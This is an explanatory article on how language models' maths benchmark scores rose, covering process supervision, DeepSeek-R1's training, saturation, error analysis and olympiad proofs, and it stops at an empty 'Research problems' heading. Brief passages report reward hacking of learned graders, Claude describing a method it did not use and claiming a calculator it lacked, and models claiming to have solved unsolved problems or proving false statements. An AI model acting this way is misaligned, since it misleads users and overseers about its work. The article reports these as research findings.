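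Arithmetic errors can't explain all of the loss on GSM8K-Hard. The solver's score fell from 94.4% to 68.0% even though it used Python, which divides large numbers as easily as small ones. The larger numbers may have made some stories so implausible that the model planned badly, or some of the altered problems may be faulty.

The conclusion also shouldn't be extended to MATH, which Sprague and colleagues left out of this experiment. Setting up a GSM8K problem is easy compared with seeing that a sum of two square roots is a sum of distances to a circle. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that the smallest Minerva model's failures on MATH involved faulty reasoning slightly more often than faulty calculation. The models in the planning experiment are also out of date. The strongest was probably GPT-4o mini or the large Llama model, both from 2024.

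### Reasoning models

Developers now train many models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before every answer. Some have a "thinking" mode that users can switch off. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) compares both modes in a model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. On MATH-500, the trained model scored 83.8% with thinking and 68.6% without. Its solutions averaged 5,445 tokens with thinking and 1,411 without, so it still wrote out steps with thinking off, and the longer chain of thought added 15 points over the shorter one.

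Much the same kinds of task seem to benefit as before. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises a benchmark by Aggarwal and colleagues on which extra reasoning generally helped with arithmetic, geometry and formal logic but did little for simple factual questions. Extra reasoning can also lower scores. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters in a text, Qwen3.6-27B, given one solved example in the prompt, scored 81.9% with thinking and 89.9% without. These tasks are very different from competition mathematics, but they show that reasoning can lead a model to a wrong answer on a question it would otherwise have got right.

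Longer reasoning may help with choosing a method as well as with calculation. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes two cases with the small model Qwen3-8B. In one, without thinking, the model wrote the correct formula but evaluated it wrongly. The other was a physics problem about a particle held more tightly in one direction than in another. Without thinking, the model used a formula for a particle held equally tightly in all directions. With thinking, it rewrote the expression, identified the difference and used the right formula. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often either kind of improvement happens.

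More text is not always better. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) compares how much four reasoning models wrote with how accurate they were on proofs in different areas of mathematics. Longer reasoning did not go with higher accuracy, and often went with lower accuracy. The extra length may not have caused the mistakes, since models also write more when a problem is hard. In Kurtulush's data, for example, solutions to MATH problems averaged 558 tokens for one equation and 839 for seven or more.

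Many of the steps in a long chain may also contribute little. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how often models reached the right answer when they continued many times from the same unfinished solution. By this measure, a step matters if adding it changes how often they succeed. On problems from MATH-500 and five other sets, such steps were considerably more common with thinking off than with it on. Solutions without thinking had dozens of steps or somewhat over a hundred, while those with thinking had hundreds or more than a thousand. A reader who checks a long solution line by line may therefore spend most of the time on lines that had little effect on the answer.

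## How training on checked solutions brought scores near the ceiling

Minerva could often solve a MATH problem in at least one of many attempts, even when majority voting picked a wrong answer. Developers can close this gap by training a separate grader to recognise good solutions, or by training the solver to write them more often. OpenAI tried a grader in 2023. Developers then trained solvers by rewarding them for their solutions, and by January 2025 the best MATH-500 score had reached 97%.

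### Grading each step

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let’s Verify Step by Step*, compared two ways of training a grader. In outcome supervision, the grader learns from whether each solution's final answer was right. In process supervision, it learns from whether each step was right. Process supervision took four stages:

1. The researchers took GPT-4 after pretraining, trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, and had it write solutions to MATH problems with one step per line.
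2. People labelled each step positive, neutral or negative, and in most of the work they stopped at the first negative one. They knew the right final answer but didn't see the official solution, which might have biased them towards one method.
3. The grader, another version of the same model, learned to predict these labels.
4. For each test problem, the solver wrote 1,860 solutions. The grader estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the product of these probabilities was the solution's score. The solution with the highest score counted as the answer.

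Suppose a solution to the problem about Tom's marbles has three steps: he has six marbles, they make 15 different pairs, and the answer is 15. Outcome supervision only labels the solution as wrong. Process supervision also identifies the error in the second step, which treats the yellow marbles as distinct. Because the grader multiplies the steps' probabilities, one doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. Ten steps at 97% each give a score of 74%, while nine steps at 99% and one at 30% give only 27%.

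The researchers ended up with about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Before joining the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 trial questions. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that the current grader rated highly despite a wrong final answer, because each contained a mistake the grader had missed. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made each label about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

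The table shows the results on MATH-500 and on 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics. The solver wrote 100 solutions to each exam question.

| How the answer was chosen | MATH-500 | Recent exams |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| Grader trained on final answers | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Grader trained on steps | 78.2% | 72.9% |

The exams came out after OpenAI had collected GPT-4's pretraining text, so the step grader's lead there can't come from memorised questions. But the two graders learned from different solutions, which makes them harder to compare. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical solutions, using the large step grader in place of human labellers. Process supervision still did better at every amount of data they tried. Uesato and colleagues had found no such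 advantage on school word problems in 2022, which Lightman and colleagues attributed to the smaller amount of feedback in that study.

The step grader also regularly picked out correct solutions to problems that the solver got right only a few percent of the time, which voting can't do. But the solver never improved, and it had to write 1,860 solutions for every problem.

Human labels are expensive, so later researchers looked for substitutes. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several, including Math-Shepherd, which has a model continue from a given step many times and rates the step by how often the final answer is correct. *LeanPRM* itself gets its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A grader trained on labels from any source is still a model making predictions, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a solver can learn to game it.

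### Rewarding right answers

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more probable. OpenAI used this method to train o1, announced in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives MATH scores of 60.3% for GPT-4o, 85.5% for an early version of o1 called o1-preview, and 94.8% for o1. On the AIME, o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computing time per answer. The announcement gives no details of how OpenAI rewarded solutions.

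The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method four months later. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning without first imitating solutions written by people. Each training step went like this:

1. The model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions.
2. For a mathematics question, a program compared the final answer, usually in a box, with the answer key. A match earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. A separate reward encouraged the model to mark where its reasoning began and ended.
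3. The program compared each solution's reward with those of the other solutions to the same question.
4. Training changed the parameters so that the tokens in better-than-average solutions became more probable and those in worse-than-average solutions became less probable, with limits on how far the model could move at once.

The comparison in the third stage uses a quantity called the advantage,

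*A* = (*r* − mean) / (standard deviation),

where *r* is the solution's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Suppose that 4 of the 16 solutions are right, and ignore the reward for format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one solution is right, its advantage is 3.9. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works on problems that a model can already solve some of the time. Minerva's results suggest that MATH has many of these.

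R1-Zero trained for 10,400 such steps and wrote more than five million solutions to problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it reached 95.9% on MATH-500. Its solutions became much longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. At one point the model began to use "wait" far more often as it went back over earlier parts of its solutions.

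R1-Zero started from a model that could already write some good solutions, and reinforcement learning made them more frequent. That model's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code. It also included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek acknowledges that these answers may have passed on some of those models' knowledge.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek made the final model, R1, by adding fine-tuning on selected solutions, some edited by people, and more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500.

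DeepSeek avoided learned graders for reasoning tasks, including graders that score each step. It had found that in long training runs, models learn to exploit such a grader's mistakes and earn high rewards for bad work, which researchers call reward hacking. A program that compares answers is harder to exploit, but it gives full reward to a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, while a good step grader would catch the error.

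R1-Zero's single attempts scored almost 18 points higher than the step grader's choice among 1,860 solutions. The gap isn't a fair comparison of the two methods, because R1-Zero started from a newer model trained on different text.

### When the test becomes the training task

MATH's format is close to ideal for this kind of training. Each problem has one short answer in a known place, so a program can check millions of solutions with very little computation. Lucky guesses are also rarer than on a multiple-choice test, where training would reward random guesses a quarter of the time and reinforce whatever reasoning came before them. DeepSeek also trained on 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, but the reward there is noisier.

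Errors in the grading program do limited harm because rule-based graders reject some correct answers but rarely accept wrong ones. Training with these graders also teaches the model to write answers in a form the program accepts, so some of the resulting rise in MATH scores may come from better formatting, particularly for models that used to lose marks for it.

DeepSeek left proofs out of the training because they are hard to check. Its 26,000 mathematics questions came from exams and competitions, ranging from regional contests to international olympiads, and all had a number, expression or equation as the answer. The problems in MATH come from similar sources and have similar kinds of answers. DeepSeek used MATH to compare its reinforcement learning algorithm with an older one, as well as to evaluate the finished model.

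In 2021, GPT-3's score with eight examples in the prompt showed how much competition mathematics a model picks up from general text, whereas R1's score shows how well a model does at a task it has practised at length. Such practice can build real skill, as it does for students who work through past papers. But MATH is no longer an independent test of such a model, because the training aimed at good results on problems with short, checkable answers. Those results are weaker evidence about proofs, or about problems to which nobody has the answer. R1's 79.8% on the 2024 AIME shows that it could handle harder problems, but these also have short, checkable answers.

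### Scores from 2021 to 2025

The table lists leading scores from the developers' own reports.

| Date | Test | Model | Score | How the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | MATH | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 6.9% | directly, after training on AMPS and MATH |
| June 2022 | MATH | Minerva (540 billion) | 50.3% | four examples, chain of thought, majority vote of 64 |
| May 2023 | MATH-500 | model based on GPT-4 | 78.2% | chain of thought, step grader's choice from 1,860 |
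| September 2024 | MATH | o1 | 94.8% | long chain of thought, single attempt |
| January 2025 | MATH-500 | DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | long chain of thought, single attempt |
| December 2021 | MMLU | Gopher | 60.0% | five examples, directly |
| March 2022 | MMLU | Chinchilla | 67.6% | five examples, directly |
| December 2023 | MMLU | Gemini Ultra | 90.0% | chain of thought |
| September 2024 | MMLU | o1 models, better of two | 92.3% | long chain of thought, single attempt |
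| January 2025 | MMLU | DeepSeek-R1 | 90.8% | long chain of thought, single attempt |

The way of answering changed almost as often as the model did, so the table doesn't measure progress in the models alone. For example, the 2023 model scored 69.6% with majority voting, so the step grader supplied about 9 of the 28 points it gained over Minerva. The later scores come from single attempts, but those attempts could be much longer. During training, one R1-Zero solution could run to 32,768 tokens, as many as 64 Minerva solutions of 512 tokens each.

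Different testers can report very different scores for the same model. OpenAI gives 60.3% for GPT-4o on MATH, while Sprague and colleagues measured 73.3% with a chain of thought.

Reasoning training raised MMLU scores much less than MATH scores. The MATH score rose by 34.5 points from GPT-4o to o1, but the two o1 models scored only 3 to 4 points above GPT-4o's 88.0% on MMLU. This matches the earlier finding that a chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics, though MMLU scores also had less room to improve.

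### The forecast of 10³⁵ parameters

In the MATH paper, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% if the trend with model size continued. The estimate is easy to reproduce. Between the GPT-2 models with 0.1 and 1.5 billion parameters, the score rose from 5.4% to 6.9%. Fifteen times as many parameters is 1.18 tenfold increases, so each tenfold increase added

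1.5 / 1.18 ≈ 1.3 points.

Raising the score from 6.9% to 40%, a gain of 33.1 points, takes about 26 tenfold increases in parameters. Starting from 1.5 × 10⁹ parameters, that gives roughly 10³⁵.

Minerva passed 40% the following year with 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters, although it needed majority voting to do so.

Extending the GPT-2 trend to 540 billion parameters gives a score of about 10%, close to the 8.8% that PaLM scored at that size. Among the PaLM models, each tenfold increase in size added about 4 points, three times as much as in the GPT-2 family. Even at that faster rate, a score of 40% would require more than 10¹⁹ parameters, which is impractical.

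The assumption that only model size would change was wrong. Minerva was PaLM with further training on mathematical text, and it could choose the most common answer among many written solutions. Hendrycks and colleagues had made their forecast conditional on the trend continuing, and they argued that real progress would take new algorithms. They were right that size alone wouldn't be enough. But Minerva's gains came largely from more mathematical text, which had looked unpromising in 2021. When Hendrycks and colleagues added about three gigabytes of questions and answers from a mathematics website to the training of a small GPT-2 model, its score went from 6.2% to 6.0%.

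### What forecasters expected

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the MMLU and MATH papers, commissioned the 2021 forecasting competition mentioned earlier. Participants could consider new methods as well as larger models, and they competed for a prize pool of $5,000 per question. They still expected the best MATH score in June 2022 to be only 12.7%, but it was 50.3% (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). They also underestimated MMLU scores, and both results were far out in the tails of their probability distributions.

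The size of the MATH error depends on the coincidence that Google released Minerva's result on June 30, 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so the same forecast would have been too high a day earlier. But a longer-term forecast was also too low. Steinhardt had paid another group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026, and Minerva's 50.3% was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

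A year later the record used for the forecasts was 69.6%, the majority-voting score of Lightman and colleagues' solver. The step grader's 78.2% didn't count, because the rules restricted what data a system could train on. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the 69.6% was close to the forecast Steinhardt had made after seeing Minerva's result. Lightman and colleagues had fine-tuned the solver on its own solutions that reached the right answer, only to teach it to write one step per line, but Steinhardt suspected that this had also raised its accuracy. If so, the fine-tuning was a simple version of the training that DeepSeek later used at scale.

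Other groups also underestimated the pace. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who are generalists with strong track records, at first gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. The best score had passed 55% by mid-2023. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of the tournament, found that participants had underestimated progress on both MATH and MMLU, and that superforecasters had underestimated it the most.

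Forecasts of the top MATH score became accurate once there was little left to predict. Barnett (2021) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, what the record would be by 2025. The community forecast 95% and the result was 94.8%, but the question closed more than three months after OpenAI had published that score for o1.

### Too close to the top to separate models

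OpenAI stopped using MATH to compare its best models when it announced o1, on the grounds that leading models did too well on it, and used the AIME instead. A model that scores 97% on MATH-500 gets 15 problems wrong. Its standard error is

√(0.97 × 0.03 / 500) = 0.0076,

or about 0.8 percentage points, and a 95% Wilson interval runs from about 95.1% to 98.2%. If two models both score around 97% and their errors are unrelated, they need to be roughly two points apart, or ten problems, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. R1 beat R1-Zero by 1.4 points. Since even a perfect model could gain only three points on one with 97%, MATH-500 has almost no room left to show which of two leading models is better.

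Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest score any model has achieved. If the top scores are indistinguishable but still far below the maximum the test allows, they call this stagnation, because a new method may spread the scores out again. MATH was arguably stagnant in 2021, when every model scored between 3% and 7%.

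One index of saturation is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and the fifth-best model divided by the standard error of the difference. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the standard error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of these reached 0.9.

These counts depend heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They replace the number of questions with its square root, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. A test with 500 questions is then treated as if it had about 22. Suppose the best model scores 97.3% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 96.0%. The index is 0.94, which counts as very high saturation, but with the actual number of questions it would be 0.27, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the actual numbers, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the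 same, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough figure. In the example, though, the two scores are too close to show which model is better, whichever number of questions is used.

The study also casts doubt on some popular remedies for saturation. Benchmarks with written answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, so MATH's format probably did little to protect it. Benchmarks that kept their questions secret weren't clearly less saturated either, but there were only four of them. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Larger ones were less so, partly because the saturation index assumes less noise on larger tests.

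Stanford HAI's 2026 index reports that evaluations meant to challenge models for years now saturate within months, and that models have reached or approached the human baseline on the AIME, the exam OpenAI turned to when MATH became too easy. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, now lists MATH-500, the 2025 AIME and MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU) as legacy evaluations on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. None of the nine tests in the company's current index is a set of school competition problems, and models can use tools in six of them.

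## Errors inside written solutions

A MATH score doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a model makes or whether its working is sound, so someone has to read the solutions to find out. In 2022, researchers who did this found mostly errors in reasoning and calculation. By 2025, models calculated fairly reliably but still got crucial steps of proofs wrong. In 2026, the best model wrote nearly perfect proofs for a national olympiad.

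### Mistakes in Minerva's solutions

Lewkowycz and colleagues sorted 201 wrong solutions from the smallest Minerva model by type of mistake. The table gives their counts and one of their examples for each type, with the right answer in brackets.

| Type of mistake | Solutions | Example problem | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect reasoning | 82 | Jenny makes twice as many free throws at each practice as at the one before, and 48 at the fifth. How many did she make at the first? (3) | Halved 48 once instead of four times and answered 24 |
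| Incorrect calculation | 70 | What is 8 − 5*x* + 4*x*² when *x* = −2? (34) | Wrote 8 + 10 − 16 = 4 |
| Misunderstood question | 22 | John is 31 years younger than his dad, and their ages add up to 53. How old is his dad? (42) | Gave John's age, 11 |
| Incorrect fact | 16 | *f* has degree 3 and *g* has degree 5. What is the degree of 2*f* + 4*g*? (5) | Added the degrees, which is right for a product but not for a sum, and answered 8 |
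| Solution too short | 4 | Simplify √(∛(√(1/729))). (√3/3) | Jumped from the sixth root of 3⁻³, which is correct, to 1/3 |
| Invented mathematical object | 4 | What is the cube root of 4⁵ + 4⁵ + 4⁵ + 4⁵? (16) | Brought in a factor of ∛1 from nowhere and answered 4 |
| Other | 3 | | |

The calculation example contains two slips. The model subtracted 16 instead of adding it, and 8 + 10 − 16 is 2, not 4.

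Most of these types fit one of the five steps of solving a problem. A misunderstood question is a failure of reading, an incorrect fact is a failure of recall, and an incorrect calculation is a failure to carry out the method. Incorrect reasoning, which Lewkowycz and colleagues defined as a mistake in how the steps connect, is mostly a failure in choosing a method. But some errors are hard to classify. In the problem about John, the model set up the right equation and solved it correctly, so it arguably failed only at stating the answer. In solving √400 = √81 + √*n*, it dropped all the root signs and got *n* = 400 − 81 = 319 instead of 121. Lewkowycz and colleagues counted this as a calculation error, but it could equally be an incorrect fact about roots.

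Reasoning and calculation errors account for three-quarters of the smaller Minerva model's mistakes in this sample. Lewkowycz and colleagues chose problems that the middle-sized model got right, so the proportion may not hold for all of Minerva's failures. On problems too hard for both models, failing to find any workable method was probably more common. On the 15 problems that only the smaller model got right, the middle-sized model's main weaknesses were also reasoning and calculation.

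### Right answers from faulty working

Lewkowycz and colleagues also checked how often the middle-sized model reached the right answer through incomplete or incorrect reasoning. They read its solutions to 100 random MATH problems, 20 from each difficulty level.

| Difficulty level | Right answers with faulty working |
|---|---|
| 1 | under 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | under 5% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 5 | 30% |
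| All levels, weighted by how often the model was right | 8% |

The 30% rate at level 5 is a rough estimate. Even if it comes from 20 right answers, six of them with faulty solutions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. Still, it makes sense that the rate would be highest on hard problems, because the model finds sound solutions to them less often, so lucky answers make up a larger share of the right ones.

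One problem asks how many whole numbers from 25 to 250 are not perfect cubes. That range has 226 numbers, and four are cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216), so the answer is 222. The model cubed 25 and 250, took the logarithms of the results as 4 and 7, and computed 7 − 4 + 1 = 4 "perfect cubes". It then subtracted 4 from 226 and got the right answer.

In another problem, Arnold waters his cactuses every 9 days and feeds them every 60 days. He did both last Tuesday, and the question is on which day of the week he will next do both. The smallest number divisible by 9 and 60 is 180, and 180 days is 25 weeks and 5 days, so the answer is Sunday. The model used 90 instead of 180, subtracted 7 without justification, and also reached Sunday. With only seven possible answers, it isn't very surprising that a wrong solution reached the right one by chance.

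Faulty working was more common when the model rarely found the right answer. Lewkowycz and colleagues read 25 solutions whose right answers had each appeared only once in 256 attempts. They labelled the working in 10 of them (40%) as faulty, though they give the rate as roughly 30%. They judged another four correct but too brief.

One of those four is actually wrong. The problem is to multiply sin(arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5) by sin(arcsin 0.5 − arcsin 0.4). The model replaced the two factors with 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and multiplied them to get 0.09. The factors are really about 0.80 and 0.11. Their product is exactly 0.09 because of the identity

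sin(*x* + *y*) · sin(*x* − *y*) = sin² *x* − sin² *y*,

which the solution never mentions. Counts of faulty solutions can therefore be too low even when experts do the reading, because a right answer makes a false step easy to overlook.

### How small slips add up

A long solution gives a model many chances to go wrong. If a solution has *n* steps and each is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that all are correct is *p*ⁿ.

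| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

On 20-step problems, raising the reliability of each step from 98% to 99.9% raises the success rate from 67% to 98%. MATH-500 scores rose by a similar amount, from 69.6% for the best majority-voting result in 2023 to 97.3% for DeepSeek-R1. A large rise in a benchmark score may therefore come from a small improvement in each step.

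This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is probably false. In Kurtulush's experiment with Qwen-2.5, the model solved 88.3% of the MATH problems with one equation when it wrote out its steps. If each equation carried the same independent risk of error, it would have solved about 42% (0.883⁷) of the problems with seven equations. It solved 82.7% of those with seven or more. Its failures probably came from a few difficult steps or misread questions.

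The calculation also assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. Suppose a model makes an error in 2% of its steps but later finds and repairs nine out of ten of these errors. Only 0.2% of the steps then leave an error behind, and the success rate over 20 steps is 0.998²⁰ = 96% instead of 67%. Reasoning models like DeepSeek's R1-Zero often recheck their work. For such models, the number of steps matters less than whether they can detect a mistake. Rechecking may not help a model that has misunderstood the question, because it can easily misunderstand it the same way again.

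### How a model adds two numbers

Written working splits a problem into small calculations, but the model still has to do each one inside its layers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines whether models do this with a general procedure, like the column method children learn, or from memory. The researchers studied four models, mainly Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

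To find the parts of the model that matter, the researchers replaced the activity of one part at a time with its activity on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the answer's probability changed. The parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these calculations. A neuron is a single unit whose activity depends on the input. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the answers right.

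Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and others when the first number is even. Each neuron makes the answers that fit its pattern slightly more probable. The right answer to 226 − 68, which is 158, fits many patterns, so its probability rises the most. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of memorised rules rather than a general algorithm or a memorised list of answers.

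Researchers tested this explanation by switching off all the neurons for one type of pattern. Accuracy on calculations that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other calculations. The calculations the model got wrong matched more rules on average than those it got right, although the researchers had expected it to fail when too few rules applied. However, the matching rules gave slightly less total support to the right answer when the model was wrong than when it was right.

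These results may not hold for all models. In the four models, a number of up to three digits is usually a single token, so the model doesn't receive the separate digits that the column method needs. Nikankin and colleagues point out that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something closer to an algorithm. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve that circles as it rises, and propose that the models add by combining positions on it, much like turning the hand of a clock.

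Researchers at Anthropic found that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by combining rough estimates with exact rules. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates that the sum is near 92 and, at the same time, works out from the last digits, 6 and 9, that it ends in 5. Together these give 95. The model also uses this last-digit rule outside arithmetic exercises, such as when it predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal by adding the volume number to a year ending in 9. When the researchers replaced the rule with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model relies on the rule.

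When asked how it got 95, Claude answered that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the usual school method, but the researchers saw a different one inside the model. The explanation probably differs from the computation because the model learned to explain addition from text written by people, and learned to do addition separately.

A written solution can therefore be correct without describing how the model reached its answer. The Anthropic researchers found that when Claude needed the square root of 0.64, it computed the square root of 64, as it wrote. But when it needed the cosine of 23,423, it apparently guessed, though it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have.

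### Proofs at the USA Mathematical Olympiad

Proofs are graded on their working. In March 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues tested models on the six problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) for *Proof or Bluff?* (2025). They ran the tests within hours of the problems' release, so the models could not have seen them in training. High-school students qualify for the USAMO through earlier contests, including the AIME, and must prove their answers.

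Each model tried every problem four times. Four judges with experience of national olympiad teams or their selection graded the solutions, and two of them marked each solution separately. A complete proof was worth 7 points, and the judges gave partial credit for real progress. The researchers added newer models later, and the judges could sometimes tell which model had written those solutions. The four best results all come from these newer models.

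| Model | Average points out of 42 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 25% |
| o3 | 9.1 | 22% |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 2.0 | 5% |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 5% |
| Five other models | 0.9 to 1.8 | 2% to 4% |

The original DeepSeek-R1 had scored 97.3% on MATH-500 and 79.8% on the 2024 AIME. USAMO problems are harder than those on either test, so the drop to 5% isn't only due to the need for proofs. But one of the problems shows how far apart an answer and a proof can be. It asks for all positive integers *k* such that

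(C(*n*, 0)ᵏ + C(*n*, 1)ᵏ + … + C(*n*, *n*)ᵏ) / (*n* + 1)

is an integer for every positive integer *n*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. For *n* = 2 the expression is (1 + 2ᵏ + 1)/3, which is an integer only if *k* is even. This rules out odd values of *k*, and trying a few more cases suggests that every even *k* works. A program that compares final answers would give full marks for "all even numbers". The difficult part is proving that even values of *k* work for every *n*, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7.

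One model, QwQ, even got the final answer wrong. It correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but then put only the number 2 in a box. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed answer.

The judges recorded the first serious mistake in each solution and sorted these into four types:

- **Logic:** an unjustified or invalid step. Claude 3.7 proved a claim for one coefficient of a polynomial and then treated it as proved for all of them.
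- **Assumption:** an unproved or false premise. In the geometry problem, o3-mini took for granted that a certain point lay outside a circle, when it didn't.
- **Creativity:** a basically wrong approach. In a problem about a game between Alice and Bob, most models argued that Bob could always win, although Alice can.
- **Algebra or arithmetic:** a serious calculation error. The original DeepSeek-R1 made more of these than the other models.

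Logic errors were the most common. Models often generalised from a few small cases, or called a crucial step trivial without proving it. Such shortcuts can work well when only the final answer counts. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't. In two attempts, however, o3 admitted that it could not give a rigorous solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited theorems that don't seem to exist, especially when it was stuck.

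### Which errors became rarer

Calculation errors seem to have declined the most. They made up about a third of the mistakes in the Minerva sample, but Petrov and colleagues found that 2025 models were generally strong at algebra and arithmetic without a calculator. The comparison isn't exact, because olympiad proofs usually involve less arithmetic than MATH problems, but the geometry problem provides some support. All nine correct solutions to it used long algebraic calculations instead of geometric insight, so the models could do demanding calculations without a serious mistake. DeepSeek-R1 also improved between versions, and the judges found no critical calculation errors in the May 2025 version's work.

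Models can still miscalculate on less familiar tasks. In *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability*, Culleton and Chang (2026) gave ChatGPT textbook problems about forces on objects at rest in three dimensions. It generally followed the right procedure but got wrong numbers. It answered all 25 problems in a simpler set correctly in text form, 17 when a diagram replaced the description, and 15 when the numbers in the diagrams also changed. The perfect score on text means little, since the problems came from ChatGPT itself. Culleton and Chang attribute the drop mainly to multi-step reasoning. But changing the numbers raised the score on the multi-step problems from 40% to 60%, so 25 problems are probably too few to establish the cause.

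A more persistent weakness is that models write "proofs" of false statements. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) measures this on MathArena, a platform for mathematics tests run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT. The researchers took results from recent papers, made each one false, for instance by reversing an "if … then" statement, and asked models to prove it. A model passed if it recognised that the statement was false or said it couldn't prove it. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 38%, and many other models less than 20%.

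This helps to explain why a model can write excellent solutions to contest problems and still mislead its users. The statements to be proved in contest problems are almost always true, so a model rarely has to consider whether a proof exists, which is often the main question in research.

### From 5% to 98% in a year

Scores on olympiad proofs rose quickly after the spring of 2025. In July, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI earned 35 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a gold-medal score, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites a Google DeepMind announcement from the same month that an advanced version of Gemini had officially reached the gold-medal standard.

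Models' proofs for university-level contests improved too. In December 2025, the MathArena team submitted models' solutions to the Putnam, an undergraduate competition in North America, and the official jury graded them. A DeepSeek model scored 86%, which would have put it among the top three human participants. It ran inside a scaffold, a program that organises repeated calls to the model.

GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the USAMO of March 2026, far above the best score a year earlier. *Beyond Benchmarks* puts that earlier score at just under 5%, counting only models released before the 2025 exam. Petrov and colleagues count Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 25%, among the models available by then.

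| Model | Final answers | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 79.8% (AIME 2024) | 5% (USAMO 2025) |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% (AIME 2026) | 98% (USAMO 2026) |

The gap between models' final-answer and proof scores opened when reinforcement learning raised scores on problems with checkable answers. By spring 2026 it had closed for the best model but remained wide for others. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 78% on MathArena's final-answer competitions but scored 47% on the USAMO, which requires proofs. The open-weight model DeepSeek-v4-Pro scored 76% and 61%, respectively. The USAMO has only six problems, too few to rank models with similar scores, but these gaps are large.

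Automatic grading of proofs improved over the same period. In 2025, Petrov and colleagues had models grade the USAMO solutions using the marking scheme and a correct solution. Some models were far too generous. Human judges gave QwQ an average of 1.2 points out of 42, but o3-mini gave it 23.8. In 2026, a jury of three models gave almost every solution the same score as the human reviewers did. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate of the three, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 66% for work that deserved 47%.

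Better graders may have helped close the gap, because they make it easier to train models on proofs, which DeepSeek had left out of R1's training.

### Research problems

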